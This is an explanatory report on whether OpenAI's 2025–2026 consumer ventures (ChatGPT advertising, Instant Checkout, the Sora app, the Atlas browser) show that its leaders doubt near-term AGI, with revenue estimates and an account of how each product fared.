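# Do advertising, shopping and consumer products show that AI labs do not expect AGI soon?

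## Why would advertising and shopping count as evidence about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to build AGI. Google DeepMind and other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, share that goal. Since 2025 OpenAI has also entered ordinary consumer businesses, including advertising, shopping, a social video app, a web browser and hardware devices. Some critics think a company that expected AGI within a few years would not pursue these businesses, so they take the products as evidence that OpenAI's leaders do not expect it that soon.

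### What AGI means, and what a timeline is

The labs do not agree on a definition of AGI, and OpenAI has used more than one. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a later OpenAI web page, describes it more simply as systems "generally smarter than humans". The charter's definition is easier to check, since one could in principle go through paid jobs and see which ones machines do better than people.

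Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for AGI. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI must match the best humans in every cognitive ability. It would have to come up with something like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and it would also need physical skill. Kantrowitz suggested that most people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because some human has done each of these things. He thought AGI in this sense was five to ten years away.

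Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks by contrast that AGI arrived with the first large language models, the kind of AI that runs ChatGPT. George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that, on this view, how general a system is doesn't depend on how clever it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the early language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularized the term "AGI", told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

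By September 2026 the term AGI had become looser still. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra that month, company president Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had once expected a single big moment, but he told reporters, including Emily Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by M.G. Siegler (2026), quotes Brockman at the launch calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal force as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it no longer does, and Siegler thinks it is now only a marketing term.

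Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already shifted the emphasis in principles he published in April 2026. Compared with the 2018 charter, they focus less on a future AGI and more on AI as a tool that is changing work and education now, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

From here on, AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, which is the sense closest to the charter's.

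A timeline is a person's or company's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A careful estimate spreads probabilities over a range of years, though people tend to quote a single date. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. It gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Here, a "short" timeline is one that puts AGI within about three years. Someone who put the chance of that at 40% could honestly say that AGI could be very near, but would still need to plan for the 60% chance that it takes longer.

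### Why critics watch what the labs do

Lab leaders have often said in public when they expect AGI, but they have a financial interest in the answer. Andrew Griffin, in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, calls years of threats and promises from AI companies "a plea for funding". The leaders often make their predictions in openly commercial settings. At Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2026, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He was on stage with the head of Amazon's cloud business, and Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that the two companies had expanded their partnership, with up to $25 million in credits for customers who use the models. The prediction may be right, but Altman had a commercial reason to make it whether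 or not he believed it.

People disagree about how far to discount such talk. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, its author compares the labs to car makers and says that asking the industry seems reasonable if you want to know how fast cars will be in five years. A reader objects that car makers gain from exaggerating, since governments that believe them may subsidize their research. The author ends up giving company leaders' views some weight without deferring to them. The reader would rather trust workers and technicians talking off the record, but admits that they are biased too.

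Ignoring the leaders altogether seems too strong. If the talk is a bluff, it has to fool investors with a great deal of money at stake, and it will hurt the bluffer badly once the promised date passes. Not everyone in the business talks this way, though. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, an article from late 2025, cites Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, who compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Most experts in the study that Gizmodo covered doubted that superintelligence would come by 2030, though on average they still expected AI to transform a great deal. So a leader who forecasts AGI within three years is taking a contested position, and outsiders have good reason to look for other signs of whether he believes it.

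Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want or believe from what they do, not from what they say. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1938 for consumers, whose purchases economists can observe but whose tastes they cannot. Critics of AI labs use it to infer beliefs, which is harder because any choice depends on both beliefs and wants. A man who leaves home with an umbrella probably expects rain, but we can infer this only because nearly everyone dislikes getting wet. Similarly, inferring a lab's AGI timeline from its advertising business requires knowing what the lab wants the advertising money for.

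### The argument in steps

None of the critics sets the reasoning out formally. Put together from their remarks, it runs:

1. AGI would be worth so much that any advertising or shopping business would be trivial beside it.
2. A lab's staff, compute (the chips, data centers and power that AI runs on) and management attention are scarce.
3. A lab that expected AGI soon would therefore not spend them on advertising or shopping.
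4. OpenAI does spend them on advertising and shopping.
5. So OpenAI does not expect AGI soon.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. Few people would deny that OpenAI spends something on these products, though they may well disagree about how much.

The labs' own leaders have encouraged people to think that AGI would dwarf an ad business. Hassabis said in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and have it ten times faster. If he is even roughly right, revenue from ads in a chatbot is trivial by comparison. But "AGI" is loosely defined, which weakens the inference from advertising to what a lab expects. Altman told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that the term is under-defined, and that he wished everybody could agree that AGI had "whooshed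 by" on the way to superintelligence. Brockman announced the AGI era less than eight months after OpenAI had announced its first tests of advertising. A person who thinks AGI can arrive without changing most of the economy has no reason to turn down advertising revenue, however soon he expects it. The argument therefore applies only to someone who has predicted, for the near future, the kind of AGI that would make such revenue pointless.

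Consumer products don't obviously take scarce resources away from AGI research. Griffin quotes Altman's reply to critics who complained on social media when the video app launched, in which he said OpenAI was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort". If so, most of the people building a video feed or an ad system would not otherwise be building AGI. But generating video uses a lot of compute, and the same chips could run experiments. Outsiders can only guess how much management attention these products take.

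The argument depends mostly on the claim that a lab expecting AGI soon would not pursue ads, which assumes that ad money does nothing to bring AGI closer. In the same reply, Altman said that OpenAI needed capital and hoped to make some money from such products "given all that compute need". OpenAI's 2018 charter already anticipated having to "marshal substantial resources", so he did not invent this reason in 2025. Whether such products make enough money for that to be a good answer depends on figures given later in this report.

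### Who makes the argument

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport gave the fullest version of this argument in an October 2025 essay, *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* Sora, which OpenAI launched on September 30, 2025, is an app for making short AI-generated videos and scrolling through other people's. Fortune (2025) described it as a bid for the audiences of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Newport doubted that it could cover its costs. The videos were expensive to generate, users needed a $20-a-month subscription to make up to 50 low-resolution clips, and TikTok is far cheaper to run. But he thought Sora's survival mattered less than the fact that OpenAI had released it at all. (OpenAI moved to close it in March 2026.) A company that still believed its technology was about to run large parts of the economy, he wrote, "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck selling ads"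 against fake videos of historical figures wrestling. Nor, he argued, would it be considering erotica for adults, as Altman had been the week before.

OpenAI was not yet selling ads when Newport wrote, so he was predicting part of the conduct he offered as evidence. He was right about ChatGPT. His account of what the company used to believe is less well supported. He cites Altman's comparison of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, with the first atomic bomb. He also cites a 2021 essay in which Altman promised upheaval "sooner than most people believe", a phrase that gives no date. His other source is a warning by Dario Amodei that AI might soon automate half of white-collar jobs. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival lab, so his statements are not evidence of whether OpenAI's products contradict OpenAI's beliefs.

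*Pure fad, pure novelty* in The Daily Dot reports a blunter complaint from Hank Green, a science communicator with a large online following, in a video about Sora. "If the business model of OpenAI is advertising, then it's nothing," he said, because the business model was supposed to be that 40% of people lose their jobs and OpenAI does the work for a fraction of the cost. His complaint is about what the company is worth. Someone who believed in the promised business would be dismayed to see a much smaller one replace it, whatever OpenAI's leaders expected about AGI.

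Others turned Green's remark into a claim about what OpenAI believed. *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas?*, posted on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about AGI for many years, asks why the company was spending "manpower, compute, and management focus" on such products (Atlas is its web browser) when it could be racing toward more powerful AI. One person who answered agreed with Green that the aim was to sell ads like a traditional social media company, and added that this was not what one would expect from a company that thought it was building an AGI.

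Most of the thread discussed other explanations. The questioner had guessed that investors wanted revenue, that the products would yield training data, that they kept employees happy, and that OpenAI was short specifically of AI researchers, so it could hire other people to build products without slowing the research. Some of those who replied thought that video models teach an AI how the physical world behaves, or that an AI will need a browser to act in the world. Another saw the products as the first pieces of an "everything app", which they thought was the only sort of business that could justify OpenAI's valuation. Each of these would explain the products without any change in OpenAI's AGI timeline. But they are guesses. The questioner had mainly asked for public statements by OpenAI or first-hand knowledge, and got almost none.

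Hassabis is the most prominent person to have endorsed the argument, though only in passing. In January 2026, days after OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, Kantrowitz repeated to him a joke from social media that people whose business model is advertising must be nowhere close to AGI. "I think those are tells," Hassabis answered. He added that actions speak louder than words, and that if Altman and others claim AGI is around the corner, "why would you bother with ads then?" He called that a reasonable question but did not claim to know the answer.

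He then raised a different objection, that people must be able to trust an assistant to work on their behalf, and that advertising could muddy its recommendations. He made the same point that week in Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), where he also said there was nothing wrong with ads in themselves. This objection would apply equally if AGI were fifty years away, so it is not evidence about timelines.

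Hassabis is not a neutral witness. He competes with OpenAI, and his lab's owner, Google, makes most of its money from advertising. He told Kantrowitz that Google had no plans "at the moment" for ads in its Gemini app. But his position is consistent with his own estimate that AGI was five to ten years away. A company that expects to wait that long has good reason to sell ads and build smart glasses, a project on which he said he was spending his own time. If selling ads is evidence about what a lab expects, it counts only against people who claim that AGI is very near.

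### Three conclusions that critics run together

Critics have drawn at least three different conclusions from AI labs' advertising, shopping and consumer products, often several at once. The following sections test each one.

One claim is that the leaders privately expect AGI late, whatever they say in public. Hassabis hinted at this, and it accuses them of insincerity. To support it, a critic needs evidence about what particular people believe, and a product launch is only indirect evidence of that.

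A weaker conclusion is that the leaders are unsure and are hedging. According to one of the LessWrong answers, ordinary products would let OpenAI survive as a normal technology company if AGI does not come for decades. Leaders can hedge in this way without lying. One who puts the chance of AGI within three years at 40% would hedge, and so might one who puts it at 80%, if the remaining 20% meant bankruptcy. The relevant evidence is how much of its budget the company stakes on each outcome.

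The last claim is that the technology has stalled. This is about AI models, so it could be true even if every lab leader sincerely believed the opposite. Within about a paragraph, Newport moves from what a company that believed in imminent upheaval would do to a company that has finally realized its invention "isn't powerful enough" to remake the world all at once. Griffin, writing just after Sora's launch, took the disappointing reception of GPT-5 as a sign that adding data and computing power no longer brought the gains it once had. Another LessWrong answer calls stalling the simplest explanation, because OpenAI could have chased engagement from 2023 on but did so only when more promising routes to better models had failed. The products are weak evidence for any of this, because testing the models that came afterwards is a much more direct way to find out.

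## How did OpenAI come to sell advertising, and how large is the business?

In an on-stage interview in 2019, Altman said that OpenAI had never earned any revenue and had no idea how it might. He had made investors a soft promise that once OpenAI built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. That plan had no use for advertisers, but OpenAI gave it up well before it sold an ad. By 2024 it was selling its models to businesses and charging consumers $20 a month for a better version of ChatGPT.

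### From "last resort" to launch

Altman had also said that he disliked ads. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quotes a 2024 talk at Harvard in which he called the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". He objected that ads set a company's interests against those of its users. He considered them a last resort, and preferred to have rich people pay for better AI so that everyone else could use ChatGPT for free.

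Altman's objection, like Hassabis's worry about trust, has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive, so he could drop it without changing his forecast. His reversal suggests that OpenAI wanted the money more than in 2024, or that he had become less worried about the conflict of interest.

OpenAI's public position on advertising shifted slowly. On December 3, 2024, Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told the Financial Times that the company was considering ads and wanted to be "thoughtful about when and where we implement them". An OpenAI representative told Axios that the company had no current plans to introduce them. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion that October and was losing billions of dollars a year.

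We know OpenAI was building an ad system by late 2025 mainly because Altman paused the work. On December 2, 2025, as competition from Google grew, he declared an internal "code red" and told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that the order paused ad development entirely. That same month, OpenAI hired Benji Shomair, who had helped build Meta's ad business and is now a vice president of monetization, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*.

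The pause gives some support to the critics' premise that a lab's staff and attention are scarce, since Altman presumably thought the ad work was using something he needed elsewhere. But he stopped it for the sake of ChatGPT, which is itself a consumer product, so the episode doesn't show that ads were slowing AGI research. The pause was also short. On January 16, 2026, 45 days after the memo, OpenAI announced that it would test ads.

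Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced the ChatGPT ad tests in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The tests began in the United States on February 9. Goldman (2026) notes in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that many people in the industry had long thought ads were inevitable because the models cost so much to run.

### The reasons OpenAI gives

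The main reason OpenAI gives for selling ads is that they let it offer free and cheap versions of ChatGPT to people who will never pay for a full subscription. Most users are in that position. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 and more than 100 million paying customers, counting consumers and business seats. Roughly one user in twelve pays, and some paying users are on the cheap plan that carries ads.

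Executives have tied this reason to AGI. Shomair told an industry conference that OpenAI's mission "actually requires" an ad business, since AGI cannot benefit everyone if only subscribers can use it. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* reports that Samantha Jacobson, another OpenAI advertising executive, told an audience at Advertising Week New York that OpenAI had pursued ads "so that all of humanity could benefit from AGI". The trade press received both remarks with some amusement.

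The argument that OpenAI sells ads to give everyone access is better than its reception suggests, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose ads over its earlier plan. Altman's 2024 plan would also have given poor users free access, with rich subscribers paying for it. Subscriptions may not bring in enough to cover a billion free users, or OpenAI may want to spend the subscription money on something else.

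OpenAI has given a second reason, similar to Altman's for Sora, that the money helps pay for compute. When the tests began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the free and Go tiers need a lot of infrastructure, that ads "help fund that work", and that this lets the company keep improving its AI.

### How an ad reaches a conversation

ChatGPT shows ads on its free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. Subscribers to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise don't get them. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. At first it showed ads only to logged-in users, but by May advertisers in the US could reach logged-out users too, according to Digiday's *Expand thoughtfully*.

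Many eligible ChatGPT users still see no ads, so OpenAI could show far more ads without adding users. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites estimates from the analytics firms Similarweb and Graphite that 43.4% of eligible users saw ads in the US, 45.7% in the UK and 27.8% in Mexico.

In October 2026 two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, published a description of how the system picks an ad. As Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* sets it out, the steps are:

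1. A language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator processes the conversation and writes one or more search queries for things the user might want to buy.
2. The ad system uses those queries to retrieve candidate ads, then filters and scores them.
3. The highest-scoring candidates enter an auction, which picks the winner and sets the price.
4. If nothing suits the conversation, the user sees no ad. The engineers call this "an ordinary, successful outcome".

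In one example, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe company's new products. The orchestrator might combine the two into a query for hiking shoes, although the user never connected them and a search engine would normally treat them as separate requests. If the user has left personalization on, the orchestrator also uses nonsensitive information from earlier conversations. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland did not get personalized ads at first.

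Datta and Gopalratnam also told AdExchanger, for *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, that OpenAI trained the orchestrator to judge whether an ad would help the user, and only then to consider what the advertiser gains. Advertisers can suggest situations in which their ad would fit, but they cannot buy keywords as they can on Google.

ChatGPT's ads sometimes seem not to match the conversation. On November 10, 2026, the developer Juozas Kaziukėnas asked ChatGPT for an image and saw an ad while he waited, though he said his conversation had nothing to do with dogs or pet food. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reproduces a screenshot. One screenshot doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that OpenAI sometimes shows a poorly matched ad rather than none.

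OpenAI has changed how it prices ads more than how it matches them. At launch, ads cost $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to PPC Land. Tubefilter, citing The Information, reported that this price was about triple Meta's average. OpenAI quickly moved away from such exclusive terms. In May it opened a self-service tool, Ads Manager, to US businesses, and by the end of August advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or used bidding that aims at an outcome such as a sale. Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that OpenAI recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

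At $60 per thousand views, OpenAI earns six cents per view. At $4 per click, it earns the same amount only if about 1.5% of viewers click. Charging per click moves the risk from the advertiser to OpenAI, which now earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. New Street Research, a firm that advises investors, had assumed about $5 per click but has since cautioned that this may be too high, according to Digiday.

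### The promises about answers and data

OpenAI published five principles with its January announcement. In the two most important, it said that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see or buy users' conversations. In the other three, it promised that ads will serve its mission, that users can control their data and always have an ad-free option, and that it will put trust ahead of revenue and not optimize for time spent in the app. OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

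OpenAI says the orchestrator runs separately from the model that writes the answers. That is a sensible design, but the company's description is the only evidence for it, and an outsider who sees only the finished answer cannot directly confirm it.

OpenAI's policy on sensitive topics is also more specific than its January statement that ads could not appear near health, mental health or politics. Datta told AdExchanger that OpenAI trains models to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who should see no ads, from people learning about mental illness in general, who might see them.

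OpenAI seems to have kept to the letter of its promise about data. When it began the tests, it said that advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. In the autumn, a senior executive told Adweek that advertisers could not expect reports on the prompts behind their ads. But OpenAI has meanwhile added standard advertising tools, including a tracking pixel, which is code that sends an ad platform data on what people do on the advertiser's own site, and "custom audiences", a term that usually means lists of particular people an advertiser wants to reach. In February OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. The new tools can be compatible with that promise, though each one makes the guardrails more important.

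In November OpenAI also removed a related assurance from its help page on shopping, which had said that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that no OpenAI partnership influenced them. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that the page now says only that the results are not ads, and refers readers to an explanation of how ChatGPT selects them. AdExchanger offers the cynical reading that OpenAI is making room for paid influence outside its official ads. The change doesn't prove that, but OpenAI had little reason to delete the assurance if it still intended to honor it.

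### Growth in 2026

OpenAI reported on March 26 that the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, about six weeks after launch. That figure scales recent revenue up to a full year, so OpenAI had earned only a small part of it. The pilot had more than 600 advertisers by then, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*, which cites CNBC.

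Ads came to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then by August 11 to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and later that month to 31 European countries. On August 31, OpenAI said in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the business had reached an annualized $1 billion and had tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries. On October 21, it announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that the expansion would bring the total to 89, and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, but it also gives 63 for September, and adding 26 to that makes 89.

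OpenAI's October advertiser count includes everyone who has ever run a campaign, even those who tried it once and left. Adthena, a firm that tracks search ads, found 6,333 distinct brands advertising on ChatGPT in August across the US, Australia, the UK and the EU, up from 1,082 in June. Its count is bound to miss small local businesses, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's, and both counts rose steeply.

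The mix of advertisers has broadened too. Sensor Tower estimates that shopping fell from 38% of US ad spending on ChatGPT in April to 20% in September, while financial services rose from 2% to 13%. It is less clear whether the ads are worth the money for these companies. OpenAI cites an online retailer that earned three dollars in sales for every dollar of advertising over 28 days, but OpenAI chose that example itself, and Digiday found that it was unclear how many clicks lead to purchases.

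OpenAI kept adding ad formats through the autumn. On October 5 it announced an image ad that appears while ChatGPT draws a picture, and users began to see it in November. At the end of October it introduced a wider standard ad and let all advertisers try ads with several images (Schwartz 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*). Later updates let businesses outside the US build an AI agent that answers customers' questions inside ChatGPT, and some of those businesses can pay to promote their agent (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*).

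### Can the business earn $2.5 billion in 2026?

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion of ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Before launch, an unnamed person close to the company told the Financial Times to expect "low billions" in 2026. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cited a Fortune report that OpenAI was on track for $2.5 billion in "booked" ad revenue for the year.

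The August run rate doesn't fit that number if the number means money earned in 2026. The run rate grew tenfold from March 26 to August 31, doubling about every seven weeks. If the growth was smooth, ads had earned only about $0.2 billion in total by the end of August. The table shows what the last four months of the year would add under different assumptions.

| Assumption for September to December | Ad revenue earned in 2026 | Run rate at year's end |
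|---|---|---|
| No further growth | about $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Run rate keeps doubling every seven weeks | about $1.1 billion | about $6 billion |
| Growth fast enough to earn $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | over $20 billion |

In the last case the run rate would have to double every four weeks. Holiday shopping could speed up growth for a while, but a year-end rate above $20 billion would be more than half of what OpenAI seems likely to earn from all sources in 2026. So the $2.5 billion probably measures something else. "Booked" revenue may include money that advertisers have committed but not yet spent, some of it for ads that will run in 2027. The figure could also be a run rate, which would have reached $2.5 billion in early November if the spring and summer trend had continued.

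EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* said the August milestone put the 2026 target "within closer reach", which is true only on one of those looser readings. PYMNTS was still quoting the August figure in late October, and the early December reports on OpenAI's finances give totals for the whole company without a separate figure for ads.

### How much of OpenAI's revenue is advertising?

Ads are a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's total annualized revenue had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). The $1 billion from ads is about 2.5% of that.

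A full-year comparison gives a similar result. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, says OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. Ads would make up about 3% of that if they earned $1.1 billion, and about 7% if they earned the full $2.5 billion. The report's figures come from unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The $1 billion run rate and the counts of advertisers and countries come from OpenAI itself.

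According to the same report, OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. A year of ad revenue at the August rate would cover about eight days of that. So ads made almost no difference to what OpenAI could spend on compute in 2026, and the argument that they help pay for AGI depends on revenue in later years.

OpenAI's other sales were still growing when it turned to ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled each year since 2023. Ads were therefore not a "last resort" in the sense that OpenAI had run out of other customers.

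### The forecast for 2030

OpenAI's ad revenue would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for four years to grow from $2.5 billion in 2026 to its target of $100 billion in 2030. That target is more than a third of the current revenue of Google's ad business, which took decades to build and brings in about $265 billion a year, according to Goldman.

New Street Research, an outside firm, also expected more than $100 billion in ad revenue within four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (July 2026). Digiday reported that the firm forecasts growth in commercial chats from 45.9 billion in 2026 to nearly 380 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow forty times while chats grow about eight times, so each commercial chat would have to earn about 26 cents, up from about 5 cents if OpenAI took in $2.5 billion in 2026. At $5 a click, about one commercial chat in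 nineteen would have to produce a click.

Of OpenAI's ad figures, the 2030 target is the hardest to reconcile with a short AGI timeline, provided that OpenAI's leaders believe it themselves. Someone with a short timeline in 2026 expects AGI by 2029. A $100 billion ad business in 2030 depends on people still choosing hotels and hiking shoes, a year after AGI, much as they do now, and on companies still paying to influence them. That could happen in a world with AGI, but it is unlikely if the AGI can tell investors how to earn their return, as Altman has suggested.

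## What became of OpenAI's shopping, video, browser and device projects?

OpenAI's ad business grew through 2026, but the company closed or cut back most of the other consumer products that critics had cited. Of the three Newport had pointed to (a video app, ads and erotica), only ads were left by that summer.

| Project | Start | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | Launched September 29, 2025 | OpenAI removed it in March 2026 |
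| Sora app | Launched September 30, 2025 | OpenAI announced its closure on March 24, 2026 |
| Atlas browser | Launched October 2025 | OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would close it on August 9 |
| Adult mode | Altman raised it in October 2025 | OpenAI had apparently dropped it by July 2026 |
| Hardware device | OpenAI bought Jony Ive's startup in July 2025 | Still in development, with no sales before the end of February 2027 |

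The dates matter because the critics' underlying question is what OpenAI is willing to commit to. A company that drops a product after five months has committed little to any view of the future, so we can learn more from a product that takes years to build and years more to earn back the investment.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout so that people could buy things without leaving a conversation. At first, users in the US could buy single items from American sellers on Etsy, and OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, a company that runs online stores for other businesses, would follow. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) explains how a purchase worked:

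1. The user asked a shopping question, and ChatGPT listed relevant products from across the web.
2. If the seller took part, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, the address and the payment.
3. ChatGPT sent the details to the seller's own system through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared format for such messages that OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe and released for anyone to use.
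4. The seller accepted or declined the order, charged the customer and shipped the goods.

OpenAI therefore didn't need its own warehouses or payment system, which must have made the project cheap to start. Sellers paid OpenAI a small fee on each purchase. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) treats the fee as a new source of revenue for a company that was burning many billions of dollars a year.

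OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But according to the same announcement, when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered, among other things, whether each merchant offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI explained this as a convenience for the user, and it may have been, but it also meant that a seller who paid the fee could have an edge over one who did not.

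Shoppers do not seem to have taken to buying inside ChatGPT. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told WIRED that customers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

OpenAI quietly removed Instant Checkout on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). A spokesperson said it was "moving to Apps", meaning programs that retailers run inside ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would focus on search and product discovery, where it had seen early adoption (CNBC, cited in Retail Insight Network's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*). On March 24, OpenAI acknowledged in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not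 been flexible enough, and said merchants could use their own checkouts.

OpenAI stopped handling purchases but kept working on shopping. In the March 24 post it also announced better product comparisons, and said that Target, Best Buy, Wayfair and other large retailers were already sending it their catalogs. Walmart opened an app inside ChatGPT where customers could link their accounts and pay through Walmart. OpenAI presumably lost most of its fees from purchases, but they can't have mattered much to its finances. Five days before the removal, Amazon had announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

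The launch and retreat are little evidence of when OpenAI expects AGI, because a company could have made the same attempt and drawn the same lesson whether or not it expected AGI soon. OpenAI tried a cheap way to earn a commission, but retailers wanted more control over their customers, and shoppers preferred to pay on sites they knew.

### The Sora app

Sora was much more expensive to run. Its model made high-definition clips of up to 25 seconds, and each one took minutes to generate and used far more processing power than text or a still image, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

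The Sora app reached the top of Apple's US download chart soon after its release, but people lost interest quickly. New downloads fell 32% from November to December, a month when most apps do well, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Daily users peaked at a million and later fell below 500,000, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Kotaku's *OpenAI's video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day*.

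The Journal's figure for the losses, about $1 million a day, comes from one unnamed person. If it is right, by the end OpenAI was losing more than $2 a day for each daily user, or over $60 a month for someone who opened the app every day. That is three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription.

According to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026), Forbes had estimated a much higher figure of $15 million a day in spending on generating videos, and quoted an executive who called the situation "currently completely unsustainable". The figures may differ partly because Forbes estimated spending while the Journal reported a loss after any revenue. They may also describe different months. But a fading app is unlikely to have earned $14 million a day, so at least one figure is probably far from correct.

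The two estimates of Sora's losses suggest different levels of commitment from OpenAI. Over the 175 days between launch and the closing announcement, a steady loss of $1 million a day, the Journal's figure, would come to about $175 million. Forbes's estimate of $15 million a day would come to $2.6 billion. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, or roughly $123 million a day. On the Journal's figure, Sora took less than 1% of that, which would make it a small experiment by OpenAI's standards. On Forbes's estimate it took about 12%, which would make it a serious bet, though one the company could still drop quickly.

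When OpenAI announced the closure on March 24, a spokesperson attributed it to focus and growing demand for compute. The company also ended the service that let other businesses build on Sora and dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT. It said the Sora researchers would keep working on simulations of the physical world for robotics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which also draws on the Journal, reports that OpenAI canceled its training runs for new video models and moved the compute to coding, business products and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

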